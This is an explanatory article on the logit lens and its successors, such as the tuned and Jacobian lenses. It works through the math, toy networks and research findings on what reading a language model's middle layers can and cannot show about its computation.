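# The logit lens and its variants: what reading a model's middle layers in words can and cannot show

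## How the logit lens reads a middle layer

A large language model predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Between layers, the text exists only as long lists of numbers that people can't read. The logit lens turns the numbers at a middle layer into a ranked list of words by applying the conversion that the model itself performs only after its last layer. Researchers have used the method since 2020, along with several successors that correct for its weaknesses, to study how models recall facts, translate and do arithmetic, and more recently to audit models for hidden aims.

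The answer to a prompt about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun is red, which depends on the unstated fact that the planet is Mars. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026) gave a prompt of this kind to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and applied the logit lens at a series of depths. In the upper part of the network, the top word was *Mars* and then *red*. Below about 58 percent of the model's depth, the lens produced fragments such as *vah* and *valea*.

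The word *Mars* appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. It names an intermediate concept that the model must work out on the way. Its appearance in the list suggests that the model first identifies the planet and then looks up the colour. The central question about the logit lens and its successors is whether the list is enough to support that explanation, and answering it requires some knowledge of what the lens does to the layer's numbers.

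### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which has 1,600 numbers in the largest version of the model. The model keeps one vector for every position in the text. This vector starts out encoding the token at that position, and by the last layer it has to encode a prediction of the next token.

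GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and each of its layers consists of two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions. The feed-forward block, which many papers call the MLP, then processes each position on its own. Neither block replaces the vector it receives. Each computes an update and adds it to what was already there:

h(after attention) = h + attention update

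h(after the layer) = h(after attention) + feed-forward update

This running total is usually called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and notes that it does no processing itself. In the paper's terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "writes" to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. Whatever a layer writes stays in place unless a later layer cancels it.

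A vector from the middle of GPT-2 has 1,600 entries, as the final vector does, and is a partial sum of that final vector. This matters for the logit lens because any operation that works on the final vector will at least run on the middle one.

The model turns the final vector into a prediction in three operations. The first is normalization, which brings the vector to a standard size. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a simpler variant that skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

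The logit lens then multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of each row with the vector is that token's score, or logit. The score is high when the vector points the same way as the row.

Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so the values are all positive and sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no meaning without the others.

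### The formula

Write h_ℓ for the residual stream after layer ℓ, and u_k for the update that layer k adds. In a model with L layers, the ordinary output step is

output = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + u_ℓ₊₁ + … + u_L))

and the logit lens is

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Both lines use the same normalization and the same W_U. They differ only in the later updates, which *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) describes the lens as setting to zero. After the last layer there are no later updates, so the lens gives exactly the model's own output. The calculation doesn't affect the model's run, so a researcher can take a readout (the ranked list or distribution for one layer and one position) at every layer.

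Papers differ in how much they claim a readout shows. An appendix to *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025) takes the lens to show what the model "knows" at a layer, independently of the layers above. *What do your logits know?* (2026) more carefully defines the readout as the model's prediction "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream". The formula supports only the second description, and in a real run later layers always add something. Training also shapes h_ℓ as input for layer ℓ+1, which has different requirements from W_U, so a vector may carry everything the next layer needs and still decode to gibberish.

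*interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced and named the logit lens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the bottom of the model and, transposed, to turn vectors into logits at the top. Vectors at both ends make sense when translated into tokens with this matrix. The post tries the same translation on the vectors in between, such as those from the 12th or 33rd of 48 layers, and finds that they mostly make sense too, with guesses that get closer to the final prediction as depth increases. Its plots leave out the normalization's learned scale and offset, which the formula above includes in norm.

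nostalgebraist chose the word "lens" because the method is only one way of extracting information from the activations (the numbers a model computes as it runs), and expected them to hold other information that scores over tokens would not reveal. One limit is that each row of W_U belongs to a single token, so a concept whose name the vocabulary splits into pieces can show up only as a piece. Gurnee and colleagues saw this with a related lens on a prompt whose unstated step was photosynthesis, where the nearest token in the readout was *phot*. The logit lens also assumes that middle layers represent tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer. Corrected lenses relax this assumption by applying a fitted map before the normalization.

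### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a residual stream of two numbers and no normalization. The rows of W_U are (1, 0) for *cat*, (0, 1) for *dog* and (−1, −1) for *the*. After layer 1, the residual stream is (1, 0.5).

The logit for *cat* is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1. The logit for *dog* is 0.5, and the logit for *the* is −1 − 0.5 = −1.5. Raising *e* to these powers gives about 2.72, 1.65 and 0.22, which sum to 4.59. Dividing each number by the sum gives a readout of 0.59 for *cat*, 0.36 for *dog* and 0.05 for *the*.

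Layer 2 adds (−0.5, 1.5), and the residual stream becomes (0.5, 2). The same arithmetic gives probabilities of 0.18, 0.81 and 0.01. The leading candidate has changed from *cat* to *dog*. Layer 2 is the last layer, so *dog* is also the model's actual prediction.

| Token | Row of W_U | Logit after layer 1 | Probability | Added by layer 2 | Logit after layer 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
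| cat | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.59 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.36 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| the | (−1, −1) | −1.5 | 0.05 | −1.0 | −2.5 | 0.01 |

The example omits normalization because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns any vector with two unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). In a real model, skipping this step would let a vector's length affect how confident the readout looks. For example, doubling (1, 0.5) to (2, 1) keeps the three tokens in the same order but raises the probability of *cat* from 0.59 to 0.73. Newer transformers normalize the input to each block but not the stream itself, so vector lengths can differ a good deal from one layer to the next. Without the final normalization, readouts from different layers would be hard to compare.

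### Measuring a readout

For GPT-2, the logit lens produces a distribution over 50,257 tokens for every layer at every position. This is too much to inspect in full, so three summaries have become standard, all of which already appeared in nostalgebraist's post.

The simplest readout is the top token. The post prints it in a grid, with positions running across and layers up, and outlines each cell whose top token matches the model's final choice. In the toy model, the cell for layer 1 would show *cat* without an outline.

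The top token alone doesn't show how close other tokens came, so the post also reports the rank of one token in the ordered list. That token is the model's top choice at the final layer, which may differ from the token that came next in the text. In the toy model, *dog* has rank 2 after layer 1 and rank 1 after layer 2. Rank 2 is not very informative when there are only three tokens, but a token ranked tenth of 50,257 is already close to the top.

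The third summary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares whole distributions. If p is the model's final distribution and q is the readout at some layer, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(token) × ln(p(token) / q(token))

with the sum running over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the readout gives low probability to tokens that the final output favours. For the toy model after layer 1 it comes to about 0.43, and after layer 2 it is zero. Exchanging p and q gives 0.49 instead. Because of this asymmetry KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Commenters on the original post raised the point, and nostalgebraist added a correction: a picture of the distribution travelling along a path from input to output, with KL divergence as the length still to go, is misleading.

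Whether a readout counts as good depends on the measure. KL divergence from the final distribution and agreement with the final top token both score a lens by how well it predicts the model's output. On the planet prompt, *Mars* would count as an error under these measures because the model outputs *red*. To look for a hidden step, a researcher has to choose the word for that step beforehand and track its rank through the layers. A lens may score well on one kind of measure and badly on the other.

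### Reading a single block

The same projection also works on smaller parts of the model. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding the products. Each token's logit is therefore also a sum of contributions, one from the embedding, one from each feed-forward block, and one from each attention head (an attention block contains several heads, which operate in parallel). Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition and call a component's contribution to a token's logit its direct logit attribution. For example, the column "Added by layer 2" in the table above shows that layer 2 raised *dog* by 1.5, lowered *cat* by 0.5 and lowered *the* by 1.

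This breakdown into shares is slightly inexact because normalization divides the whole sum by a standard deviation that depends on every term. The shares add up properly only if we treat that standard deviation as a constant.

Projecting the output of single blocks onto the vocabulary can show effects that a readout of the full stream hides, because the stream contains only their sum. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a task in which a model completes a sentence with the right person's name. Projecting the output of individual attention heads showed that some promote the correct name, say *Mary*, while others suppress it, and these effects partly cancel in the full stream. In 2021 nostalgebraist also extended the original work with a notebook that looked at attention and feed-forward blocks separately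 in models of 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

Such readings call for caution for two reasons. Zhang and colleagues warn that the outputs of components inside a layer may line up with the vocabulary less well than the residual stream does. The attribution also covers only what a block adds directly to the final sum, and leaves out anything the block does by changing the input of later layers. For example, a head might contribute nothing visible to the logit of *red* and still supply the planet to the layer that finds the colour.

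### Reading a word and using it

The lens only reads. So does a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to predict a chosen property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a model's activations. Other tools change the model's run and watch what follows:

- Ablation removes a direction or component from an activation, for instance by setting it to zero, and lets the model continue.
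- Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another run, so that, in an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, a feed-forward output taken from "Paris is in" and placed in "Rome is in" turns the prediction from Italy to France.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to an activation to change the model's behaviour, as when a negative multiple of a sentiment direction makes the model write text of the opposite mood.

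The logit lens resembles a probe. Ferrando and colleagues point out that one can treat W_U as the weights of a probe whose classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Unlike a trained probe, the lens takes its weights directly from the model and needs no labelled data or training on middle layers. This avoids the risk that a classifier with enough training may learn the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. Another limitation of probes still applies to the lens. An accurate probe establishes a correlation between activations and labels, but the model may not use the information that the probe picks up. Zhang and colleagues therefore class projection onto the vocabulary as correlational evidence, and they rate interventions such as patching and ablation as strong evidence about causes.

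*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The lower layers yield bland continuations such as *been*, *not* and *a*. After layer 26, *spider* and *legs* appear among the top eight tokens, and *eight* joins them at layer 29. This order is what we would expect if the model identified the animal and then retrieved its number of legs. But the lists might look the same if the mention of webs raised *spider* and *eight* separately, since both words often occur near *webs* in ordinary writing. The article notes that a list containing *spider* is convincing partly because we already know the intended answer.

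In the toy model, the lens gives *cat* a probability of 0.59 after layer 1, mainly because the first entry of the vector is 1. Layer 2 then adds (−0.5, 1.5). It may have computed that update from the first entry, in which case changing the entry would change the update. Or it may have used only the second entry, or information at another position in the text. The readout after layer 1 is 0.59, 0.36 and 0.05 in every case, so it can't distinguish between them. Changing the first entry and running layer 2 again would help tell them apart.

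A concept is decodable at a layer if a specified method, such as a lens or a probe, can recover it from the activation there. It is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the model's behaviour in the way we would expect from its meaning. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses *Mars* to find the colour, then replacing *Mars* with another planet inside the model should bring that planet's colour into the answer. Evidence that a concept is decodable isn't yet evidence that the model uses it, or vice versa.

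## What theory says about reading a layer and using it

We can work out part of how a readout relates to the computation behind it from arithmetic alone, without running experiments. The arithmetic explains why the logit lens can produce sensible words from a middle layer. It also shows that a network could exist in which the lens gives the right answer on every prompt even though the number it reads has no effect on the output.

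### The direct path

A middle state, h_ℓ, affects the output in two ways. The final residual stream, h_L, is the sum of h_ℓ and all the later updates, so h_ℓ reaches the unembedding matrix directly as part of that sum. Later layers also compute their updates from h_ℓ, so changing it would usually change the next update, u_ℓ₊₁, and everything after it. The logit lens includes only the direct effect.

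If the layers are linear, we can write out every path. Suppose a network has two layers and no normalization, and each layer's update is a matrix times the state it receives: A₁ for layer 1 and A₂ for layer 2. With e for the embedding and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, the final logits are

W_U (I + A₂)(I + A₁) e = W_U e + W_U A₁ e + W_U A₂ e + W_U A₂ A₁ e

The logit lens after layer 1 gives the first two terms on the right, which are the paths that bypass layer 2. The missing terms contain everything layer 2 does with its input, including anything it computes from what layer 1 added. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, start from this case and note that a linear network of L layers splits into 2^L paths.

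Real layers are not linear, and the split is no longer exact. Chen and colleagues deal with this by using jets, a generalization of the Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a function near a chosen point by its value there, plus terms for its slope, curvature and so on. Write Dec, for decoder, for the final normalization followed by the unembedding matrix. The model's logits are Dec(h_L), and expanding around the middle state gives

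Dec(h_L) = Dec(h_ℓ) + Dec′(h_ℓ)(h_L − h_ℓ) + higher-order terms

where Dec′ is the matrix of Dec's derivatives. Dec(h_ℓ) is the logit lens before softmax. The logit lens is therefore this expansion cut off at order zero.

In the three-token example above, the zeroth-order term gives the readout after layer 1, where *cat* ranks first. The first-order term adds layer 2's contributions, and *dog* then ranks first. The sum equals the final logits exactly because the example has no normalization, so its decoder is linear.

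Chen and colleagues also built lenses that include the higher-order terms. They found the resulting words more meaningful on GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model on which the plain logit lens works badly. Across 100 sentences, the first-order lens matched the direction of the model's own logits more closely than the logit lens did. Some of that agreement is built in, because the first-order term contains h_L − h_ℓ, the sum of the later updates, which gives the lens information about the final state that the logit lens lacks.

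According to the paper, the remainder need not shrink as the order rises, and the expansion rewrites the computation rather than approximating it. The derivation identifies the term that the logit lens displays but does not show that the other terms are small. In the three-token example, those other terms changed the answer.

### Why middle layers share the output's coordinates

A readout makes sense only if the middle state represents tokens in roughly the same coordinates as the final state. *interpreting GPT* gives two reasons to expect that it does.

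The residual connection is one reason a model's layers tend to share the same coordinates. Each layer computes x + f(x), and training shapes only f. A layer passes x on unchanged when f(x) is zero, so the coordinates tend to stay the same unless changing them improves the model.

The other is weight decay, a penalty during training on the sum of the squared weights. It favours many small changes over a single large one. If ten layers each contribute 0.1 towards a total of 1, the penalty is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, compared with 1 if a single layer contributes the whole amount. The state should therefore approach its final form step by step.

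These are tendencies, and nostalgebraist pointed out that they do not fit everything in the post. In GPT-2, the state stopped looking like the input almost immediately after the first layer, whereas on this account the early layers should resemble the input token and gradually turn into a prediction.

*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that the bottom two layers of a 12-layer model with the architecture of GPT-2 small moved the input token into directions that do not correspond to tokens. A vector added to the residual stream before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the output, while one added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. The assumption that layers share coordinates is therefore much safer near the top of the model than near the bottom.

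The Jacobian from layer ℓ to the last layer is the matrix that describes how small changes in h_ℓ alter h_L. It is the sum of the identity matrix, which represents the direct path, and a second part, which represents the effect of h_ℓ on later updates. The logit lens in effect assumes that the second part is zero. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, note that the Jacobian gets closer to the identity near the output.

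The argument also depends on the architecture. Some older designs normalize the stream itself after every addition, rather than only each block's input, and this changes the stream's coordinates between layers. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) had to extend the lens to apply it to a chess-playing network of this kind.

### Rotation

The 2020 post also describes how the lens could fail completely. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the vector it receives in some arbitrary way. Rotation loses no information, and later layers can allow for it, but multiplying the rotated vectors by W_U would no longer give sensible words.

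In the three-token example, rotating the state after layer 1, (1, 0.5), by 90 degrees gives (−0.5, 1). The lens now assigns logits of −0.5 to *cat*, 1 to *dog* and −0.5 to *the*, so the top token changes from *cat* to *dog*. If layer 2 rotates the vector back before doing anything else, the network's output is unchanged for every input. The readout at layer 1 therefore depends on a choice of coordinates that one cannot infer from the output.

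*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that one can rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm without changing its function, provided that the same rotation applies to the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix W_U. A model with LayerNorm needs a conversion first. The paper uses this result to shrink models by deleting rows and columns of their matrices. The shared rotation also leaves the logit lens's output unchanged, because W_U rotates together with the states and every logit stays the same.

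A standard transformer cannot easily use a different rotation for each layer, because the skip connection adds the old state to the new update, and the two must be in the same coordinates for the sum to make sense. Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into every skip connection to convert from one layer's coordinates to the next. Standard transformers have no such matrix, so a layer could rotate the stream only by learning an update that cancels the old vector and writes the rotated one, which would take up some of its weights.

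The residual connection therefore makes arbitrary rotation difficult, as nostalgebraist argued, but not impossible. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) raises the same possibility for transformers that learn to classify from examples in the prompt. In Oskin's measurements, about three quarters of what a layer added to the stream was a fixed linear function of the state it received, which suggests that layers make large changes of a fixed kind. Such a function can move content away from the directions that W_U reads even if it is not a rotation.

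Describing two components in mismatched coordinates can hide a real connection between them. Oskin tested whether one component in the middle of the model passes information to a later one by comparing what the first writes with what the second responds to. The correlation was −0.02 when Oskin described the first component's output through the unembedding matrix and the second component's input in the coordinates of its own layer. It rose to +0.28 when both were in the later component's coordinates.

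### Rescaling

Rescaling the states has different consequences from rotating them. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses the fact that each block receives a normalized copy of the stream, so multiplying the whole stream by 2 does not change the block's input. For any positive numbers c_ℓ, one can therefore construct a network that computes the same function but whose state after each layer is c_ℓ h_ℓ instead of h_ℓ. The construction scales each block's output and the skip connection to match, and the final normalization removes the last factor.

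The logit lens normalizes the state before multiplying it by W_U, so its logits do not change either, nor do the ranks, probabilities and KL divergences computed from them. The length of the state does change, and so does any score computed by multiplying the unnormalized state by W_U.

The Jacobian changes as well. Its new value is

J̃_ℓ = (c_L / c_ℓ) J_ℓ

The Jacobian lens, a successor of the logit lens, multiplies the state by an average Jacobian before the normalization. The rescaling does not change its readout, since J̃_ℓ times the new state differs from the old product only by a factor that normalization removes. It does change the size of the matrix's entries. Mazaheri concludes that such quantities cannot support claims about the model, because they can change while the function stays the same. The tuned lens also adds a fitted constant vector, which does not grow with the state,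 so a researcher would have to refit it after rescaling.

Mazaheri checked the algebra on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, by doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards. The logits changed by at most 0.000014, which is rounding error. The average diagonal entry of the Jacobian doubled at layer 19 and stayed the same at layer 20, as the formula predicts.

Like rotation by layer, this construction needs a feature that a standard transformer lacks, an adjustable factor on each skip connection. Mazaheri does not claim that a trained model could rescale itself this way. The argument serves as a test for measures. If a measure gives different values for two networks that compute the same function, it partly reflects how the networks are parameterized.

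A measure can pass this test and still be poor. Mazaheri's main measure is a token's percentile rank in the vocabulary, which rescaling does not change, but it barely separates the top ranks. In a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, rank 1 and rank 25 differ by only 0.0001 on this scale. Two kinds of prompt on a larger Qwen model differed most at layer 26 when measured by percentile rank, but at layer 41 when measured by the logarithm of the rank.

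### A network in which the lens reads the wrong copy

Even with the right coordinates and a good measure, a readout can fail to show what the model uses, and a network with three numbers in its residual stream is enough to prove this.

After layer 1, the state is (a, 0, b), where a and b are each 1 or −1. The two output tokens are *yes*, whose row of W_U is (1, 0, 0), and *no*, whose row is (−1, 0, 0), so the output depends only on the first coordinate. Layer 2 adds −a + b to that coordinate and leaves the others unchanged. In ordinary data a always equals b, perhaps because layer 1 computes the answer once and writes it in both places.

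The first coordinate ends up as a + (−a + b) = b, so the final answer is *yes* when b is 1 and *no* when b is −1, regardless of a. The logit lens after layer 1 gives *yes* when a is 1 and *no* when a is −1, regardless of b.

| State after layer 1 | How it arises | Logit lens | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | ordinary data | yes | yes |
| (−1, 0, −1) | ordinary data | no | no |
| (−1, 0, 1) | a changed from 1 to −1 | no | yes |
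| (1, 0, −1) | b changed from 1 to −1 | yes | no |

On ordinary data, the lens and the final output both give the correct token a probability of 0.88, and the KL divergence between them is zero. Yet changing a has no effect on the answer, because a raises the logit of *yes* through its direct path and lowers it by the same amount through layer 2. Changing b reverses the answer but does not affect the lens's readout.

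An ordinary transformer can do all of this. A feed-forward block can compute the update as ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(a − b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Normalization would not help the lens, because all four states in the table have the same length, so RMSNorm would multiply each by the same constant.

More data would not help either. In a second network, layer 2 could add nothing, so that the answer does come from a. On ordinary data, both networks would have the same state after each layer and the same output, so recording every activation on every ordinary prompt would not distinguish them. Changing a and rerunning layer 2 would tell them apart, as would reading layer 2's weights, but reading weights is easy only in a network this small and becomes much harder when dozens of nonlinear layers follow.

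Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models keep spare copies like a. Cancellation is common. Across eighteen models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token were typically about seven times as large as the net contribution in its favour. This makes an update such as −a less unusual than it looks, but it is not evidence that the cancelled content was a duplicate.

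The size of a signal is also a poor guide to its importance. Suppose layer 1 stores 0.01b instead of b in the third coordinate, and layer 2 multiplies that coordinate by 100 before using it. The answers stay the same, but b now accounts for almost none of the variation in the state. Ostrow and colleagues prove a related result for the Jacobian lens. Its averaging selects directions for their effect on the final layer, and these directions may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations.

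In this example, the lens correctly shows that the network has computed the answer by layer 1, and the network goes on to use that answer. But the lens reads one copy of the answer, and layer 2 uses the other. Replacing the whole state, as activation patching often does, would change both copies and reverse the network's answer. This would show that the network uses the state after layer 1, but not that it uses the direction the lens reads. To test whether the network uses that direction, one has to change only that direction and see whether the answer changes.

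### Four combinations

Small variations on the same network produce every combination of decodable and used.

| | Changing it changes the answer | Changing it has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| **The logit lens reads it** | a, if layer 2 adds nothing | a, in the original network |
| **The logit lens does not read it** | b, in the original network | any value written to the second coordinate |

No cell is empty, so neither property implies the other. Only the top left cell matches the usual interpretation of a readout such as *Mars* on the planet prompt.

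Researchers have also reported the mixed cases in trained models. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes models from which probes could recover three variables, though the models used only one. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that changed a model's answers even though the logit lens could not read those answers from its middle layers.

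### Decodable by which reader?

The logit lens cannot recover the value b, but a probe applied to the third coordinate would recover it without error. Calling a value "decodable" therefore means little unless one specifies the decoding method.

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to do division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12 on a clock. They replaced the usual unembedding matrix with a small nonlinear network, which got about 95 percent of held-out answers right. A linear probe on the same activations got about 20 percent. The model was using information that the linear probe mostly could not recover. In some training runs the model happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too.

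The same paper argues that linear readers work on ordinary transformers for a structural reason. The unembedding matrix is linear, and so are the matrices with which attention moves content between positions. Saurez and colleagues prove that any feature such a matrix can decode must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. This gives good reason to expect that some linear reader will find the features that models pass on through these matrices. That reader need not be W_U, because a different matrix may decode a middle layer's content. The theorem also does not show whether the model uses a feature that a linear reader finds. In the three-number network, a and b each occupy a fixed direction in every context, as the theorem requires, but layer 2 makes the answer independent of a.

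A trained probe may also learn the task by itself. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued a great deal of information in activations. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check such results. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it, which a probe can do only by memorizing each word's label. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on real ones, such as parts of speech, its accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores selectivity.

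The logit lens requires no training, so it avoids this objection, but researchers can still introduce bias by choosing where to look. Mazaheri measured this kind of effect with a probe that identified which of twenty languages a passage was in, using whichever layer worked best on part of the training data. With shuffled labels, the same procedure scored 9 percent, compared with 5 percent expected by chance. With the real labels, it scored between 58 and 81 percent, depending on the question in the prompt. Searching dozens of logit-lens readouts for a plausible word introduces a similar bias, and a fair comparison would search for unrelated words in the same way.

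A control task also doesn't show whether the network uses the information a probe reads. A probe that read *a* in the three-number network would only have learned to pick out one coordinate, and *a* would still have no effect on the output.

The right method for reading a layer depends on the question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens to the tuned lens because the aim is to measure how close a state is to one from which the model's output step could read the answer directly. The tuned lens's fitted map would compensate for what later layers do, so it would not measure this. That compensation is useful when the question is whether the information is present at all. When the logit lens finds nothing, the information may be missing or may be in other coordinates, and a second method is needed to tell which.

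### What observation can support

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about models' internals using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung holds associations, which are claims that A occurs together with B. The middle rung holds interventions, which are claims that changing A changes B. The top rung holds counterfactuals, which are claims that B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

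The running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because something earlier could affect both the activations and the behaviour. If replacing the activations makes the model refuse, then intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but we can't conclude that we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or that the effect would hold for new kinds of attack.

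A logit-lens readout is an observation, however many layers and prompts it covers. Applied to the planet prompt, the ladder separates claims that sound alike:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| *Mars* is the top token at certain layers | The readout |
| On planet prompts, the right planet usually appears before the right colour | Readouts from many such prompts |
| Later layers use the *Mars* direction to find the colour | Runs in which only that direction changes, with a check that the colour changes to match |
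| On this prompt, the model would have answered *blue* if *Mars* had been *Neptune* inside it | The same prompt, run again with that replacement |
| The model finds the colour only in this way | Tests of the other possible routes as well |

The boundary between the upper two rungs is less clear for a language model than for a patient in a drug trial. Nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, but a researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual. It is harder to know that the edit changed only *Mars*, and an edit that changes more can produce misleading effects.

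Observation is more informative when the data are varied enough. The proof with a and b assumes that they are equal in all ordinary data. If they differed on even a few natural prompts, the final answers would follow b and the readouts after layer 1 would not, which would count against the idea that the network uses a. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general point with sentiment and topic, which no one can separate without cases in which one changes and the other stays the same. A study of readouts is therefore stronger if its prompts break the obvious correlations, for instance by including planets whose colour is not the one most often mentioned near their name.

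In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports. The researchers attribute this partly to vocabulary, since a verb such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field or may assert a cause. The statement that a layer "represents" *Mars* is ambiguous in the same way, and a reader has to look at the experiment to find out which meaning the evidence supports.

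## Lenses that correct for differences between layers

The logit lens treats a middle layer's coordinates as if they were the last layer's, and it ignores whatever the later layers add. This works badly on some models, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* gives GPT-Neo and BLOOM, two families of open models, as the main examples. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and a small model called OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In 2021, nostalgebraist had tried to improve the lens for GPT-Neo by passing the middle state through the model's last layer before applying the unembedding matrix. Even with this change, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters.

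Later lenses insert a fitted map between a middle layer's state and the final normalization. They differ mainly in what the map is fitted to do, which affects what a readout can show about the model's computation.

### The tuned lens

Later layers may add much the same vector on every input, and the model can come to rely on it. In the three-token example, suppose layer 2 always adds (−0.5, 1.5). Adding that vector to the state after layer 1 would reproduce the model's output exactly. The tuned lens therefore learns a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer.

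It also learns a matrix A_ℓ, because the states themselves change with depth. A few entries of the residual stream often vary far more than the others, and these outliers differ between layers. In Pythia 12B, an open model, two of them appear at layer 4. Even without them, the pattern in which entries vary together drifts steadily from layer to layer, and it often changes sharply at the last one. With both corrections, the lens is

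tuned lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

A map of this kind, a matrix plus a constant, is called affine. Training leaves the model alone and adjusts only A_ℓ and b_ℓ, so as to minimize the average over many texts of

KL(model's final output ‖ tuned lens(h_ℓ))

The lens is trained to match the model's own prediction, right or wrong, rather than the token that came next in the text. Training therefore does not reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model lacks, but the lens can still learn to do part of the later layers' work.

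A_ℓ is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream. At a width of 4,096, which is typical of models with about seven billion parameters, A_ℓ has 16.8 million entries and b_ℓ has 4,096. Lenses for 32 layers have about 537 million entries in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a separate unembedding matrix for each layer would have about 205 million entries. Belrose and colleagues found that such matrices also took longer to train and often predicted worse. They started every A_ℓ as the identity matrix and every b_ℓ at zero, so before training, a tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

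The main measure was perplexity, which scores how well a lens predicts the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 10 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, and its results varied less between separately trained models. On a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters, the tuned lens was better whether or not both lenses kept the last layer.

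Correcting for differences between layers also reduced bias. The logit lens systematically favours some tokens, and Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging its readouts over a large body of text and comparing the result with the model's average final output. For GPT-Neo 2.7B, the KL divergence between the two averages was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. The logit lens's large bias makes it hard to treat successive readouts as a belief that the model revises as evidence comes in. A rational belief should not drift in a direction known beforehand, because anyone who knew the direction could profit by betting on it.

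A tuned lens often still works after the model is trained further. Belrose and colleagues fitted one to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA. On one dataset, the transferred lens's KL divergence was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens fitted to Vicuna itself, and on another the two did not differ significantly.

Two other methods from 2023 have different prediction targets. Din and colleagues' linear shortcuts use regression to predict a later layer's state instead of the output distribution. With Future Lens, Pal and colleagues try to recover tokens several positions ahead from a single state.

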